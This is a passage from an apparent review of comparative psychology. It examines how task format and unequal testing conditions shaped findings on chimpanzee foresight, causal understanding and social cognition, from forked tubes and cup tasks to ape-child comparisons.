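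Engelmann and colleagues also report 15 chimpanzees and 73 per cent, while Redshaw and Suddendorf count 16 and give 72 per cent. Neither group explains the discrepancy, but it makes little difference to the percentages. A more important complaint is about repeated attempts. Engelmann and colleagues' preregistered plan allowed a chimpanzee up to three attempts at a trial if it failed to balance either platform, and excluded the trial if it still failed. Redshaw and Suddendorf note that the article does not report how often this happened or with which tube.

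Redshaw and Suddendorf also question whether the task requires any thought about alternatives. In the original test, one piece of food comes out on either the left or the right. In the platform test there are two pieces, and a chimpanzee that wants both will hold both platforms without considering alternatives. This cannot be the whole explanation, because there were also two pieces of food under the straight tube. They therefore add that an exit above each platform may have drawn the chimpanzees' attention to both pieces, whereas the straight tube drew it to only one.

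Engelmann and colleagues concede that the number of exits is a potential confound. They answer that the rope experiments did not have this problem, and that the chimpanzees in them often stopped searching once they had found the apple, so they were not simply after two rewards. This is a good defence of the rope experiments but not of the platform experiments, where there were two pieces of food. A forked tube with one arm visibly blocked would be a better control than the straight tube, because it would still have two exits but the stone could come out of only one.

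Engelmann and colleagues also separate two steps that the original test combines. The subject has to realize that the reward may come out on either side and work out that covering both exits guarantees a catch. Only the first step requires thinking about possibilities, so an ape that can do this could still fail because it never thinks of covering both exits. They suggest that researchers on both sides of the debate design the next tests together and agree in advance on what each result would mean.

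### Cups instead of tubes

Engelmann, Haux and colleagues (2023), in *Do chimpanzees reason logically?*, replaced the tubes with upturned cups in a series of tasks for up to 16 chimpanzees at Ngamba Island. The chimpanzees only had to choose a cup and did not have to catch or protect anything.

In the simplest task, the experimenter hid a piece of apple under one of two cups and then showed that one cup was empty. The chimpanzees chose the other cup 95 per cent of the time. They may have reasoned that the apple was under cup A or cup B, and not under A, so it had to be under B. But they could also have thought "maybe A" and "maybe B" separately, which is close to what Redshaw and Suddendorf propose for animals. They would then have chosen B because it was the only place left to try after A was ruled out.

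A task with three cups is harder to pass in this way. One piece of apple goes under a cup that stands alone, and another goes under one of a pair. The single cup certainly has food, while each cup in the pair has an even chance of having it. The chimpanzees chose the single cup on 51 per cent of trials, which is better than picking one of the three cups at random. But Engelmann and colleagues set the chance level at 50 per cent, following a proposal by Brian Leahy and Susan Carey about how young children think. On this view, a child guesses which cup of the pair holds the reward and treats the guess as a fact, so that cup and the single cup seem equally good. An ape that thought like this at the fork would guess which exit the food would come out of and cover only that one.

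The experimenter hid one piece of apple in each of two pairs of cups. When the experimenter showed that one cup was empty, the chimpanzees chose its partner on 48 per cent of trials, compared with 29 per cent in a control condition where the four cups stood in a single group and the chimpanzees could not be sure that cup held food. When the experimenter instead took a piece of apple from one cup, they switched to the other pair on 85 per cent of trials, compared with 75 per cent in the control. So the chimpanzees used the pairing, but they often passed over the one cup that was certain to have food. They did no better in an easier version in which the empty cup stayed open as a reminder. Engelmann and colleagues consider this weak evidence for logical reasoning, although some of them had argued from the rope and platform tests that chimpanzees consider alternatives.

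Ferrigno and colleagues had found similar scores in olive baboons but concluded that the baboons did reason logically, because they compared the scores with a chance level of a third instead of a half. They had also made the task more like foraging. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* explains that the baboons chose first from four cups and then from the remaining three, so they discovered for themselves whether a cup was empty.

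Jones and Call simplified the procedure further with chimpanzees at Edinburgh Zoo. A chimpanzee chose one of two cups, one of which hid a grape, and the experimenter then offered it half a grape instead. An ape that treats its guess as a fact should refuse, because it believes it already has a whole grape. On average, the nine chimpanzees took the half grape on 11 per cent of trials when they had seen where the grape went and on 53 per cent when they had not. Swapping after a guess is sensible, since an even chance of a whole grape is worth half a grape on average. In a second experiment, the experimenter always hid the grape out of sight, and the chimpanzees were more willing to swap with two cups than with one.

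The next experiments tested whether chimpanzees could use information about the cup they had not chosen. If the experimenter found a grape there, the chosen cup had to be empty and the chimpanzee should take the half grape. If there was no grape, it should keep its cup. At first, only two of eight chimpanzees clearly adjusted their choices. Jones and Call then moved the half grape to a separate spot, rather than putting it in place of the unchosen cup. They also had the experimenter make the same removing gesture whether or not there was a grape. Six of nine chimpanzees now adjusted correctly. On average, they took the half grape on 71 per cent of trials when it was the better choice and on 13 per cent when it was not.

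This is good evidence that chimpanzees do not always mistake a guess for a fact, and that small details of a cup task can hide what they know. It does not show how they tell the difference. Jones and Call acknowledge that an ape might become more or less confident about its cup without deducing that the grape must or cannot be there.

### A U-shaped tube on the bars

The strongest challenge to the original result came from a 2026 experiment whose designers had expected it to confirm that result. Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities*, wanted to know whether two chimpanzees could succeed together by covering one exit each. To make room for a pair, they used a tube shaped like an upside-down U, with ends 60 centimetres apart and 16 centimetres above the ground. They mounted it on the bars of the sleeping quarters at Ngamba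 Island, where the chimpanzees reached the ends through holes. The rest of the procedure, including six drops for the chimpanzees to watch, stayed close to the 2016 test. The chimpanzees had practised catching food from a single straight tube. Three of the 24 animals could not fit a hand comfortably through the hole and dropped out.

Each of the remaining 21 chimpanzees first had a session of 18 drops alone. Ten never covered both ends. Of the eleven that did, seven did so on 6 to 33 per cent of drops and four on 61 to 100 per cent. One chimpanzee, Asega, covered both ends on all 18 drops, including the first, which none of the eight apes in 2016 had done. But the chimpanzee that covered both ends on 34 of 84 trials in 2016 would have come fifth in this group. Many more chimpanzees covered both ends with the new apparatus, but most of them did so inconsistently at first.

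Warren and colleagues write that many of the chimpanzees used both hands at high rates from the time they first did so, but their figures for individual animals are more uneven. In a second solo session, after the work in pairs, eight chimpanzees covered both ends on at least half of the drops. Four of these eight had risen from 17 per cent or less in the first session to between 89 and 100 per cent. Two of the best early performers got worse, with Asega falling from 100 to 50 per cent and Indi from 61 to 22. Redshaw and Suddendorf had treated such relapses as a sign that an animal never understood why two hands work. By that standard, Asega is a doubtful case, but Minni, who rose from 78 to 89 per cent, is not.

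Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the two chimpanzees covered one end each in only 12 of 684 trials. Far more often, in 299 trials, one chimpanzee covered both ends by itself. For a fair comparison with the solo sessions, Warren and colleagues looked only at trials in which a chimpanzee had the tube to itself because its partner stayed away or left both ends uncovered. The chimpanzees used both hands significantly more often in these trials than in the first solo session, and they still used both hands more often in the second solo session than in the first.

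Warren and colleagues think that competition made the chimpanzees try harder. A chimpanzee that would settle for half the food when alone may want all of it when a rival is in the room. But every animal had the solo and paired sessions in the same order, and no comparison group spent as much time at the tube alone, so practice is an obvious alternative explanation. Two-handed covering did not increase with the number of trials, though, and the two animals with the most paired trials never became proficient. Imitation is also unlikely to explain much, because 11 of the 14 chimpanzees that ever covered both ends had already done so in their first solo session.

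Prior experience does not easily explain the result either. Twelve of the 21 chimpanzees had taken part in the platform experiment. Warren and colleagues report that seven of these twelve covered both ends at some point, as did eight of the nine newcomers. That makes 15 animals, but their table of individual results shows 14, so one of the counts must be wrong. Either way, the newcomers did at least as well as the experienced animals. But "newcomer" here means only that a chimpanzee had not taken part in the platform experiment. Judging by their names, four of the 21 had also taken part in the 2021 rope study, and three of those four eventually covered both ends on at least half of the drops. All 21 also live at a sanctuary where research is part of daily life, which may make them better at unfamiliar tasks.

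The apparatus is the most likely cause. A chimpanzee could support its weight by gripping the tube ends, as it would normally grip the bars, and still catch the food. The lower, wider-set exits may have been easier on its arms and shoulders. No part of the U led straight down from the top, so the tube was less likely to mislead a chimpanzee that expects things to fall straight down. Warren and colleagues made all these changes at once, so nobody can yet tell which one mattered. They could find out by moving the ends of the U closer together, or by taking the tube off the bars, without changing anything else.

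Warren and colleagues argue that their result is stronger evidence of either-or thinking than the platform experiment, because there was only one piece of food and the chimpanzees had no training in the two-handed response. But they leave open a simpler explanation. The ends of a tube that produces food may become attractive, and a chimpanzee that can comfortably reach both may do so without considering where the next piece will fall. The platform experiment makes this a serious possibility, since chimpanzees from the same sanctuary held both platforms about half the time when only one was in danger. This explanation would also fit Lambert and Osvath's result if an awkward posture kept their chimpanzees from reaching for both pipes. Warren and colleagues list two follow-up studies of the question as in preparation.

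The U-shaped tube experiment showed that chimpanzees will often put a hand under each exit without being taught, so their failure to do so in 2016 was partly a product of the task format. The experiment did not include a control to test whether they do this because they foresee two outcomes, such as a U with one arm visibly blocked. If they covered the blocked end just as often, the lean explanation would be right.

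### Children who have seen it done

Research with children has also tried to separate understanding the possible outcomes from thinking of the right action. In *Three-year-olds’ ability to plan for mutually exclusive future possibilities*, Turan-Küçük and Kibbe (2024) suspected that three-year-olds often fail the forked tube test because they do not think of using both hands, even though they understand that the marble may come out on either side.

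In the first experiment, 50 children aged three and four watched videos of two adults catching a marble from a forked tube. One adult covered both exits and the other covered only one. Both caught the marble every time, once on each side, so the children could not tell from the results whether one method was better. The children then had to say which adult would catch it "for sure" in the next game. A child who treats one possible outcome as a fact has no reason to prefer either adult, because one hand in the right place is enough.

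In the second experiment, 96 children tried to catch the marble themselves, half of them after watching the videos. The third was like the first, except that the videos didn't show the marble, only where the adults put their hands. Across the experiments, three-year-olds did about as well as four-year-olds when they had first seen the possible actions. Turan-Küçük and Kibbe conclude that the original test hides some of what three-year-olds understand.

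The second experiment alone would not show this, because a video of an adult using both hands gives children the answer, which they may simply copy. Redshaw and Suddendorf had set out to avoid that problem. The other two experiments are more convincing because the children did not have to use their hands. Even in those, a child could prefer the adult with two hands out because they think two are generally better than one.

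Turan-Küçük and Kibbe also describe an experiment that is harder to reconcile with their view. Leahy showed children a forked slide and a straight one, with a marble about to go down each, and gave them one container to catch a marble. The straight slide was always the better choice. Three- and four-year-olds chose it on most trials, but both age groups sometimes put the container under one branch of the fork. Failing to think of a two-handed catch cannot explain these mistakes, because the task needed only one hand.

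*Many Preschoolers do not distinguish the possible from the impossible in a marble-catching task* (Leahy, 2024) reported that only about half of four-year-olds told exits the marble could come out of from exits it could not. A child who cannot tell them apart may still pass at the ordinary fork by matching a hand to each hole. Warren and colleagues leave open much the same lean explanation for their chimpanzees. If many four-year-olds pass this way, the original comparison overstated the children's foresight and may also have understated the apes'.

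## Other animal tests whose results depended on the format

Apes did better on the forked-tube test once researchers changed the apparatus, and similar reversals have occurred in tests of causal understanding, social knowledge and foresight. The auxiliary demands behind these reversals fall into five kinds: the movement or tool an animal has to use, the load on its memory and attention, the social setting, the response that counts as an answer, and how well the task fits the way the species feeds. The kinds overlap, and changing one thing about a test usually changes others.

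### Pushing food with a stick

In 1994, Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli published a test in which food lay inside a clear horizontal tube, next to a hole with a trap beneath it. A capuchin monkey had to push the food out with a stick. If it inserted the stick at the wrong end, the food fell into the trap. The trap tube became a standard test of whether animals understand cause and effect, and most animals did badly. Völter and Call (2014), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Flexible Tool Use in Great Apes*, report that one of the four capuchins succeeded, as did two of five and three of seven chimpanzees in later studies. The successful chimpanzees needed 50 to 200 trials. The successful capuchin had only learned to use the end farther from the food, wherever the trap was.

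Researchers often added a control in which they turned the tube over, so that the trap pointed upwards and could catch nothing. If an animal still avoided the trap, they inferred that it had learned a rule without understanding why the rule worked. But Seed, Hanus and Call (2011) point out in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* that an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap. Human adults tend to avoid it too.

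A related test uses a table and two rakes, each already in place behind a piece of food. Pulling one of the rakes makes its food fall into a trap. Girndt, Meier and Call (2008), in *Task constraints mask great apes' ability to solve the trap-table task*, gave this test to 37 apes of four species, which did no better than chance. When the apes instead had a single rake and could choose where to put it, about 80 per cent chose correctly on the first trial, before they could learn from mistakes. Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares (2008), in *Tubes, tables and traps*, caution that such a change may also make the problem simpler. If so, the apes' success would not show that they could solve the original problem.

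Seed, Call and colleagues (2009), in *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, removed the tool by building a trap box with openings just wide enough for a chimpanzee to move the food with a finger. All eight chimpanzees learned to avoid the trap in 40 to 100 trials, a much better record than in the earlier studies. This does not show what they had learned, however, and only one also passed two further versions that an animal could not solve by always reacting to the same feature in the same way.

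The same team then gave 15 chimpanzees a new trap box, half of them with a tool. The tool made a significant difference overall. But only one of the eight chimpanzees with no experience of such boxes solved it, so the experiment could show little about how much a tool hampers beginners.

Völter and Call used an upright maze for a cleaner comparison. An ape moved a food pellet sideways until it dropped through a gap to the next level, and blocks closed some of the gaps. Eleven apes used their fingers and ten used a stick, with the same maze and blocks. The finger group got the food at the first attempt on 41.5 per cent of the layouts and the stick group on 29.2 per cent, where chance was 25 per cent. The finger group's advantage was clear only in layouts where the pellet never had to change direction. Apes that had already mastered the maze with their fingers coped well when they switched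 to a stick.

Using a stick therefore seems to interfere more with learning about traps than with applying what an ape already knows. Völter and Call suggest that a tool user has to track both the stick's position relative to the food and the food's position relative to the traps, which may be too much at once. If so, the trap tube partly tested the ability to divide attention.

### Remembering which tool is broken

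The psychologist Daniel Povinelli argued that chimpanzees respond to how things look and do not understand unseen properties such as connection or solidity. In one of his experiments, he showed chimpanzees a whole tool and the break in another, then laid the broken one down with its ends lined up. The chimpanzees did not avoid the broken tool.

Seed, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Chimpanzee 'folk physics'*, found the same failure in 12 of 16 chimpanzees. They also gave the chimpanzees a version in which they covered the middle of both tools after setting them down. Chimpanzees that did well at one version tended to do well at the other, so the researchers infer that most lacked enough memory or attention for the task, rather than the idea of connection. The correlation alone is weak support for this, since an ape without the idea of connection would also fail both versions.

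Seed, Hanus and Call describe a string experiment that is better evidence that apes have the idea. Five of six chimpanzees and three of six bonobos learned to pull an unbroken string instead of a broken one to get food. In another version, a lid hid the middle of the strings, and the researchers stuck a broken and an unbroken piece of string on top of it, directly above the real ones. The visible gap was as reliable a guide as before, yet none of the twelve apes learned to use it in 100 trials. An ape that had simply learned to avoid gaps should have passed both versions.

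It is less clear that memory held the 12 chimpanzees back. Schubiger, Fichtel and Mulcahy (2026), in *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring*, showed twelve apes a whole breadstick and a broken one, then covered the middles so the two looked alike. Five seconds later, the apes could choose one to eat. All twelve took the whole one on at least 10 of 12 trials, and nine did so every time. Apes can evidently remember a hidden break for a few seconds when the broken object is the food. Perhaps the difficulty comes from having to think about a tool and a reward together, as in the maze.

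Schubiger and colleagues then tested whether the apes could work out where the break was. Behind a screen, an experimenter put the breadsticks under their covers, then slid one end of each back and forth in view of the ape. The far end of the whole stick moved too, but the far end of the broken one did not. In this first experiment, only one of the twelve apes chose the whole stick more often than chance, even though the researchers had designed the task to be undemanding. From all ten experiments, they concluded that orangutans and chimpanzees do show evidence of such inference. If they are right, stopping after the first experiment would have produced another false negative.

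### Begging, competing and bartering

Chimpanzees beg from people by holding out a hand. In 1996, Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let young chimpanzees beg from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. The chimpanzees preferred someone facing them to someone with their back turned. But when one person had a bucket over their head or wore a blindfold, the animals begged from either about equally often. They appeared not to understand that a person needs uncovered eyes to see.

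In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues changed the test by making two chimpanzees compete for food, as recounted in *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* (Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues, 2025). A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee entered a room from opposite sides. Both could see one piece of food, but a screen hid a second piece from the dominant one. The subordinate, which risks a beating if it takes food a dominant animal wants, went for the hidden piece.

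In 2002, Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli made a first attempt to replicate this and found no such evidence. Bräuer and colleagues replicated the original result in 2007 and attributed the earlier failure to low statistical power and flawed methods. Critics had proposed that subordinates were only reading the dominant's behaviour, and both Hare's and Bräuer's experiments included conditions to control for this.

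Chimpanzees' later success in the competitive test casts doubt on the begging failure as evidence that they don't understand seeing, but it doesn't show why the results differed. The usual explanation is that they show this understanding when they compete and not when they have to ask for help. Competition is certainly a larger part of their lives than asking blindfolded people for food. However, the two tests also differ in whether the other party is a human or a chimpanzee, whether something covers the eyes or stands in front of the food, and what happens after a mistake. In the begging test, as in the forked-tube test, an animal that chose at random was still rewarded half the time.

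A test of foresight had a similar history. Dufour and Sterck trained chimpanzees to hand a person a particular object in return for food. The chimpanzees planned ahead for using a tool, but they failed to collect the object for an exchange an hour later. Suddendorf and Michael Corballis cited this failure as a sign that ape foresight is very limited.

Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, tried again with two chimpanzees and two orangutans that bartered with people every day. They suspected that the original animals had failed partly because nobody was present when they chose among the objects, so nothing reminded them of the coming exchange. In one condition, a person offered the objects on a tray. In the other, as in the original test, the objects lay unattended on the floor. Apes succeeded in both conditions. At least some apes can therefore do the task, but their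 success with unattended objects is evidence against the suspected cause. The apes' long practice at bartering may explain their success, though four animals are too few to tell.

### Looking instead of choosing

Apes repeatedly failed false-belief tests in which they had to choose a container of food based on what someone else wrongly believed. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues replaced the choice with short films and recorded where the apes looked.

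In the first film, a man watched someone in a King Kong costume hide in one of two haystacks. In some versions, the man then left, King Kong moved to the other haystack and then ran away, and the man came back to search. The ape watching the film knew that both haystacks were empty. As the man walked towards the middle, an eye-tracker recorded which haystack the ape looked at first. Of 40 apes, 30 looked at either haystack, and 20 of these looked first at the one where the man wrongly believed King Kong was hiding, which could easily be luck (p = 0.098). In a second film, about a stolen stone and two boxes, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the box where the man thought the stone was (p = 0.016). For the 29 apes that saw both films, the combined result was clearly above chance.

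The psychologist Cecilia Heyes offered a simpler explanation. The man in the second film wore a bright green shirt. The apes might have linked the shirt with the box that held the stone when they last saw the two together, and so looked back at that box when the shirt reappeared. They could have done this without thinking about anyone's beliefs.

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017) replied to Heyes in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, using a film in which a green semicircle replaced the man and a grey triangle replaced King Kong. If Heyes was right, the apes should have looked at the boxes much as before. They followed the shapes closely, but only 22 of 43 then looked at either box, compared with 22 of 30 in the original study. Of the 22 that looked at a box in the new film, 14 looked first at the one Heyes's explanation predicted, which is not significantly more than half.

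Krupenye and colleagues take this as evidence against Heyes, but the numbers support them less than the wording suggests. Fourteen of 22 is 64 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the original film with the stone, a difference of three apes, and 67 per cent for the film with the haystacks. A non-significant control result in the same direction does not rule out that the green shirt contributed to the original results. The drop in the number of apes that looked at all is harder for Heyes to explain, although moving shapes may give an ape less reason to expect anything to happen next.

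The apes' use of a simple rule, that people search for an object where they last saw it, could also explain the results. Krupenye and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the rule does not fit other findings about what apes know of other minds.

Even on the rich reading, whether the food-choice tests produced false negatives depends on how the ability is defined. If it is anticipating what a mistaken person will do, they did, because having to choose a container is then an auxiliary demand. But one could reasonably say that understanding a false belief includes being able to act on it. By that definition, the apes have still not passed, and the eye-tracker measured a lesser ability. Krupenye and colleagues leave the matter open and suggest that the apes' understanding may be implicit.

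### A test built for a fish

The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites and mucus off larger fish, its clients. Some clients live nearby and have to wait. Others are passing through and go to another cleaner if kept waiting. A cleaner that serves the visitor first can feed on both.

Salwiczek, Prétôt and colleagues (2012), in *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans*, turned this into a laboratory task with two plates of the same food. An animal that ate from the "visitor" plate first could then eat from the "resident" plate, but if it started with the resident plate, the experimenter took the visitor plate away. All six adult cleaners learned to start with the visitor plate within 100 trials. So did two of the four chimpanzees, but none of the eight capuchins or four orangutans. Most of the primates that failed settled on one side, regardless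 of which plate was there.

The task is awkward for an animal that learns from rewards, because the first bite is equally good whichever plate it chooses and only the second depends on the choice. Adult cleaners have more than 2,000 encounters with clients a day and may have come to the test with a suitable rule. Young cleaners, which meet visitors less often, mostly failed too, suggesting that the adults' success depended on experience and not just on their species.

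Salwiczek and colleagues then altered the conditions for the primates that had failed. All the capuchins and three of the four orangutans learned to prefer the visitor plate, but the two remaining chimpanzees still did not. When the researchers swapped the plates' roles, the adult fish and seven of the eight capuchins adjusted within 100 trials, but only one of five apes did. The researchers attribute the apes' difficulty to frustration. The apes hit and grabbed the trays and often refused to take part, even after the researchers cut the wait between trials from five minutes to 90 seconds.

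Later work suggests that primates did poorly partly because they have hands. A monkey can reach for both plates at once and may not treat the situation as a choice, whereas a fish has one mouth and must go to one plate. Zentall (2018) cites an experiment in which primates picked their option on a computer screen with a joystick and did learn the better choice. The joystick version also removed the human experimenter, so either change could explain the result. Prétôt, Bshary and Brosnan (2016), in *Factors influencing the different performance of fish and primates*, raise the possibility that species also differ in which cue they treat as the important one.

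It would be rash to conclude from the original result that wrasse are generally cleverer than orangutans, or to conclude the opposite from a test that happens to suit apes. Fish can also lose an apparent ability when the setting changes. Guppies had seemed remarkably good at telling quantities apart while foraging. *Experimental setting affects the performance* reports that when researchers trained guppies to choose between sets of dots on a screen for a food reward, most of the fish could not even tell two dots from three, although the study describes the underlying problem as identical.

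### Changes that did not help

A better format does not guarantee that apes will pass a test. In a study by Rapport Munro and colleagues, chimpanzees used a touchscreen to chase virtual animals and received real fruit for each one they caught. Two faster competitors also hunted on the screen, a gorilla that chased only dogs and an elephant that chased only rabbits. After training, each chimpanzee had to choose between a dog and a rabbit with one competitor present, and could win only by chasing the animal that the competitor did not chase. All six chimpanzees performed at chance.

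The researchers then simplified the task for nine other chimpanzees. They replaced the dog with a boar, which looked less like the rabbit, and moved everything closer. They also dropped training trials that might have been confusing. As a result, a chimpanzee could have passed without any idea of preferences, just by learning to avoid rabbits when the elephant was there. The group still performed at chance, and one chimpanzee did worse than chance.

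This failure is hard to interpret because the chimpanzees could have succeeded just by learning which option was rewarded. Chimpanzees can usually learn that, so a format in which they didn't is poorly suited to testing a subtler ability. Several of them favoured one side of the screen, which earned a reward half the time. No rival would punish a wrong choice, and they never saw a competitor choose between the two kinds of prey. But the screen can't fully explain the failure, since apes of four species had failed a 2024 test of the same ability with live human competitors. Chimpanzees may pay little attention to what others prefer.

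A familiar setting can even make animals perform worse. In one task, a peanut lies at the bottom of a narrow tube, and an ape can get it by spitting in water until the nut floats up. *Comparing the Performances of Apes (Gorilla gorilla, Pan troglodytes, Pongo pygmaeus)* reports that none of the chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo managed this, while five of 24 at the Ngamba Island sanctuary did. When given a new water dispenser, the Leipzig chimpanzees did about as well as those at Ngamba Island. They may have been so used to drinking from their old dispenser that they did not think of using its water for anything else.

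Testing animals in the forest does not settle what a failure means either. In 2022, Kathelijne Koops and colleagues reported that they had left nuts and stones for wild chimpanzees in the Nimba Mountains of Guinea. These chimpanzees do not crack nuts, although a neighbouring community does. None of them started cracking nuts during the series of experiments. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees are unlikely to invent nut cracking on their own and have to learn it from others.

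Claudio Tennie and Josep Call objected that the animals had shown too little interest in the nuts for their failure to be informative, and that chimpanzees may have to start at the right age to learn the skill. Although the setting was natural, with wild chimpanzees in their own forest, the researchers could not tell whether the animals were unable to work out how to crack the nuts or did not want them. To tell the difference, they would have needed evidence that the animals were trying.

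*What animals do not do or fail to find* describes fieldwork in which researchers followed five female chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire for 275 days and noted when they looked up into trees that had no fruit. An empty tree has no fruit smell or colour to attract attention, so a chimpanzee that stops to inspect one is probably expecting fruit. The researchers predicted that the chimpanzees would more often check species whose trees all fruit at about the same time, because finding fruit on one makes it likely that others have some too. Even an unsuccessful search is informative, because the chimpanzee shows by looking up that it wants fruit and where it expects to find it.

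## Unequal conditions in comparisons of apes with children

Most four-year-olds covered both exits of the forked tube and the apes did not, but the apes also lived in captivity and faced an experimenter of another species. When two groups differ in several ways, a gap in their scores does not show which difference caused it. Researchers call this problem confounding, and it also affects comparisons of people with AI systems.

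In a hypothetical comparison, 80 per cent of children pass a test face to face with the experimenter, while 50 per cent of apes pass it through wire mesh. The 30-point difference could be due to species, the mesh, or both. Testing a thousand more of each in the same way would make the size of the difference more certain but wouldn't explain it. Finding the cause requires testing some of the children through mesh or some of the apes without it.

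Psychologists once made this mistake about people. In the 1920s, Carl Brigham found that immigrants who had lived longer in the United States did better on the army's intelligence tests than recent arrivals. He concluded that the newer immigrants came from less intelligent peoples, although the earlier arrivals had had more time to learn English and American customs. In 1930 he withdrew the conclusion as without foundation.

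### Nine studies of other minds

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that comparative psychologists now repeat Brigham's mistake with apes. They examined nine studies that compared apes directly with children and credited the children with a better understanding of other minds. In all nine, the two groups differed in testing environment, test procedure, recruitment and earlier experience with what the task required. In eight, their ages did not overlap. One of these compared one-year-old infants with apes that were 19 years old on average.

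Some differences in procedure are hard to justify. In 2014, van der Goot and colleagues placed toys less than two metres from infants and food six metres from apes, all out of reach. About half of the infants pointed from where they were, but none of the ten apes gestured until it was as close to the food as it could get. The researchers concluded that only humans assume enough common ground with a partner to communicate from a distance. Leavens and colleagues then offered food to 166 chimpanzees at roughly the infants' distance, and about half signalled without moving closer. The apes' apparent limitation had disappeared, although many other differences in procedure remained.

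The begging experiments by Povinelli and Eddy, described in section 4, had a similar flaw. The chimpanzees had to point through a hole in a plastic barrier. Most of the children were too reluctant or embarrassed to point, so the experimenters let them put a hand on a handprint in front of the person they chose.

An ape's past experience can affect its results as much as the test procedure does. In a 1997 study, children did better than apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. Two of the eight apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up among people, and Leavens later found that these two did about as well as the children. Two animals are too few to establish which part of their upbringing helped, but their results show that apes can succeed at the task.

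Leavens and colleagues chose the nine studies as examples of claims of human superiority, so the count does not show how common the problem is across the field. They also argue that no such comparison could reveal a mental cause, because nobody can observe one directly, and that a researcher might as well attribute success to demons. This argument goes too far, and the case against the nine studies is strong without it. Explanations based on knowledge can make different predictions from those based on learned rules, as they did in the experiments with broken strings.

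### Barriers and parents

Christophe Boesch, who has studied wild chimpanzees in the Taï forest for decades, had made a similar complaint in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?* (2007). The table lists the main differences in conditions that Boesch and Leavens et al. identified.

| Condition | Typical ape | Typical child | Possible effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upbringing | Zoo, sanctuary or laboratory, sometimes without its mother | Family home | The child has had more chances to learn what the test requires |
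| Human gestures | Little experience | Daily experience from birth | Pointing tells the child more |
| Experimenter | Another species | Own species | The ape may find the experimenter harder to understand |
| Barrier | Bars, mesh or plastic | None | Gestures may be less clear |
| Parent | Absent | Often present | The child may be calmer or pick up hints |
| Age | Often adult | Usually one to five years | Older subjects may approach the task differently |
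| Recruitment | Animals the institution happens to have | Volunteers, often through advertisements | Neither group may be typical |
| Reward | Food | Often toys or stickers | One group may try harder |

Boesch looked for the effects of these differences in 23 studies that compared apes with humans. Of the 16 studies that put only the apes behind a barrier, 13 reported that humans were superior, compared with 1 of the other 7. Of the 12 studies in which children had a parent present, 11 reported that humans were superior, compared with 3 of the other 11. All ten studies with both differences reported human superiority, while none of the five studies with neither difference did. Whether the apes had a human experimenter had no significant effect.

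These figures are striking but also confounded. The studies ranged from visual search to telling intentional actions from accidental ones, and toddlers are more likely than older children to need a parent in the room, so the topic or the children's age may explain part of the pattern. Boesch suggested adding control trials to measure the effect of each difference, which would settle the matter better than counting published studies. He knew of nobody who had done this.

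### Do captive apes represent their species?

Boesch's broader objection is that captive apes cannot represent their species, because animals develop the abilities their surroundings demand. For example, chimpanzees raised in isolation failed to recognise themselves in a mirror, while others with a richer social life succeeded. In *Mothers, environment, and ontogeny affect cognition* (2020), he applies this objection to Povinelli's experiments on what chimpanzees understand about objects, which relied on seven animals that had grown up together in captivity. Boesch thinks their upbringing rules out any conclusion about chimpanzees in general.

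Tomasello and Call (2008), in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, replied that experimenters already control for most of the differences between conditions. Tomasello (2018), in *Great Apes and Human Development*, cites apes that failed a false-belief test but did well when they had to tell whether someone knew something. Both tests used the same experimenter and basic procedure, so an ape that could not cope with a human experimenter should have failed both.

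This answers the simplest version of the complaint well. If apes are 5 points behind children on one test and 40 points behind on another, a barrier can explain the pattern only if it lowers the apes' scores much more on the second. But it might do so if the second test is harder to follow, because a moment's inattention would then do more damage. A control also cannot reveal a problem that affects only the test of the ability in question. Apes mostly failed the early tests that Tomasello's group ran on what they know about other minds. Tomasello recalls that almost all of these tests required the ape to cooperate with a person, unlike Hare's competitive test in section 4.

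Tomasello and Call also found no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and some evidence that they have more, especially if people raised them. Tomasello notes that captive gorillas and bonobos regularly use tools, although wild ones do not, and that captive apes point things out to people. In *Listening to the Appeal from the Wild*, Boesch (2020) argues that such successes are irrelevant because the animals might have achieved still more in better conditions.

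The apes raised by people show that captivity need not hold an ape back, which weakens Boesch's objection. But they also show how much upbringing can change what an ape does, so the average score of apes not raised this way is a poor measure of what the species can do.

Studying wild apes avoids the problem of captivity but makes it harder to isolate causes. Boesch counts Tomasello and Call among those who hold that only experiments can control for rival explanations, and his own observations show why they might think so. Wild chimpanzees in the Taï forest carry stones to trees to crack nuts. On average they had five suitable stones within 300 metres, and in 63 per cent of cases they took the one closest to the tree. Boesch infers that they compare distances between places they cannot see. They may, but a chimpanzee might also find the closest stone simply because it searches near the tree.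 Researchers would have to move the stones to tell the difference. Boesch points out that researchers can run experiments in the wild, citing work in Kenya that showed vervet monkeys learn from one another's alarm calls what kind of predator is near.

The children in these studies may not represent their species either. In Boesch's review, most Western middle-class children passed a false-belief test by the age of four, most Mofu children in Cameroon by nine, and most Tainae children in Papua New Guinea had still not passed at 14. The test may have been poorly suited to some of these children. Tomasello, however, cites a study that found that imitation, pointing, helping and other basic social skills appeared at nearly the same ages in three very different cultures. Western samples may therefore be adequate for studies of infants and toddlers, but they are a riskier basis for claims about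 older children.

### Giving the test to adults

Researchers can also give the same test to human adults, who certainly have the ability. If many of them fail, an ape's failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. David Leavens's group calls this the Horowitz Validation Protocol, after the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz.

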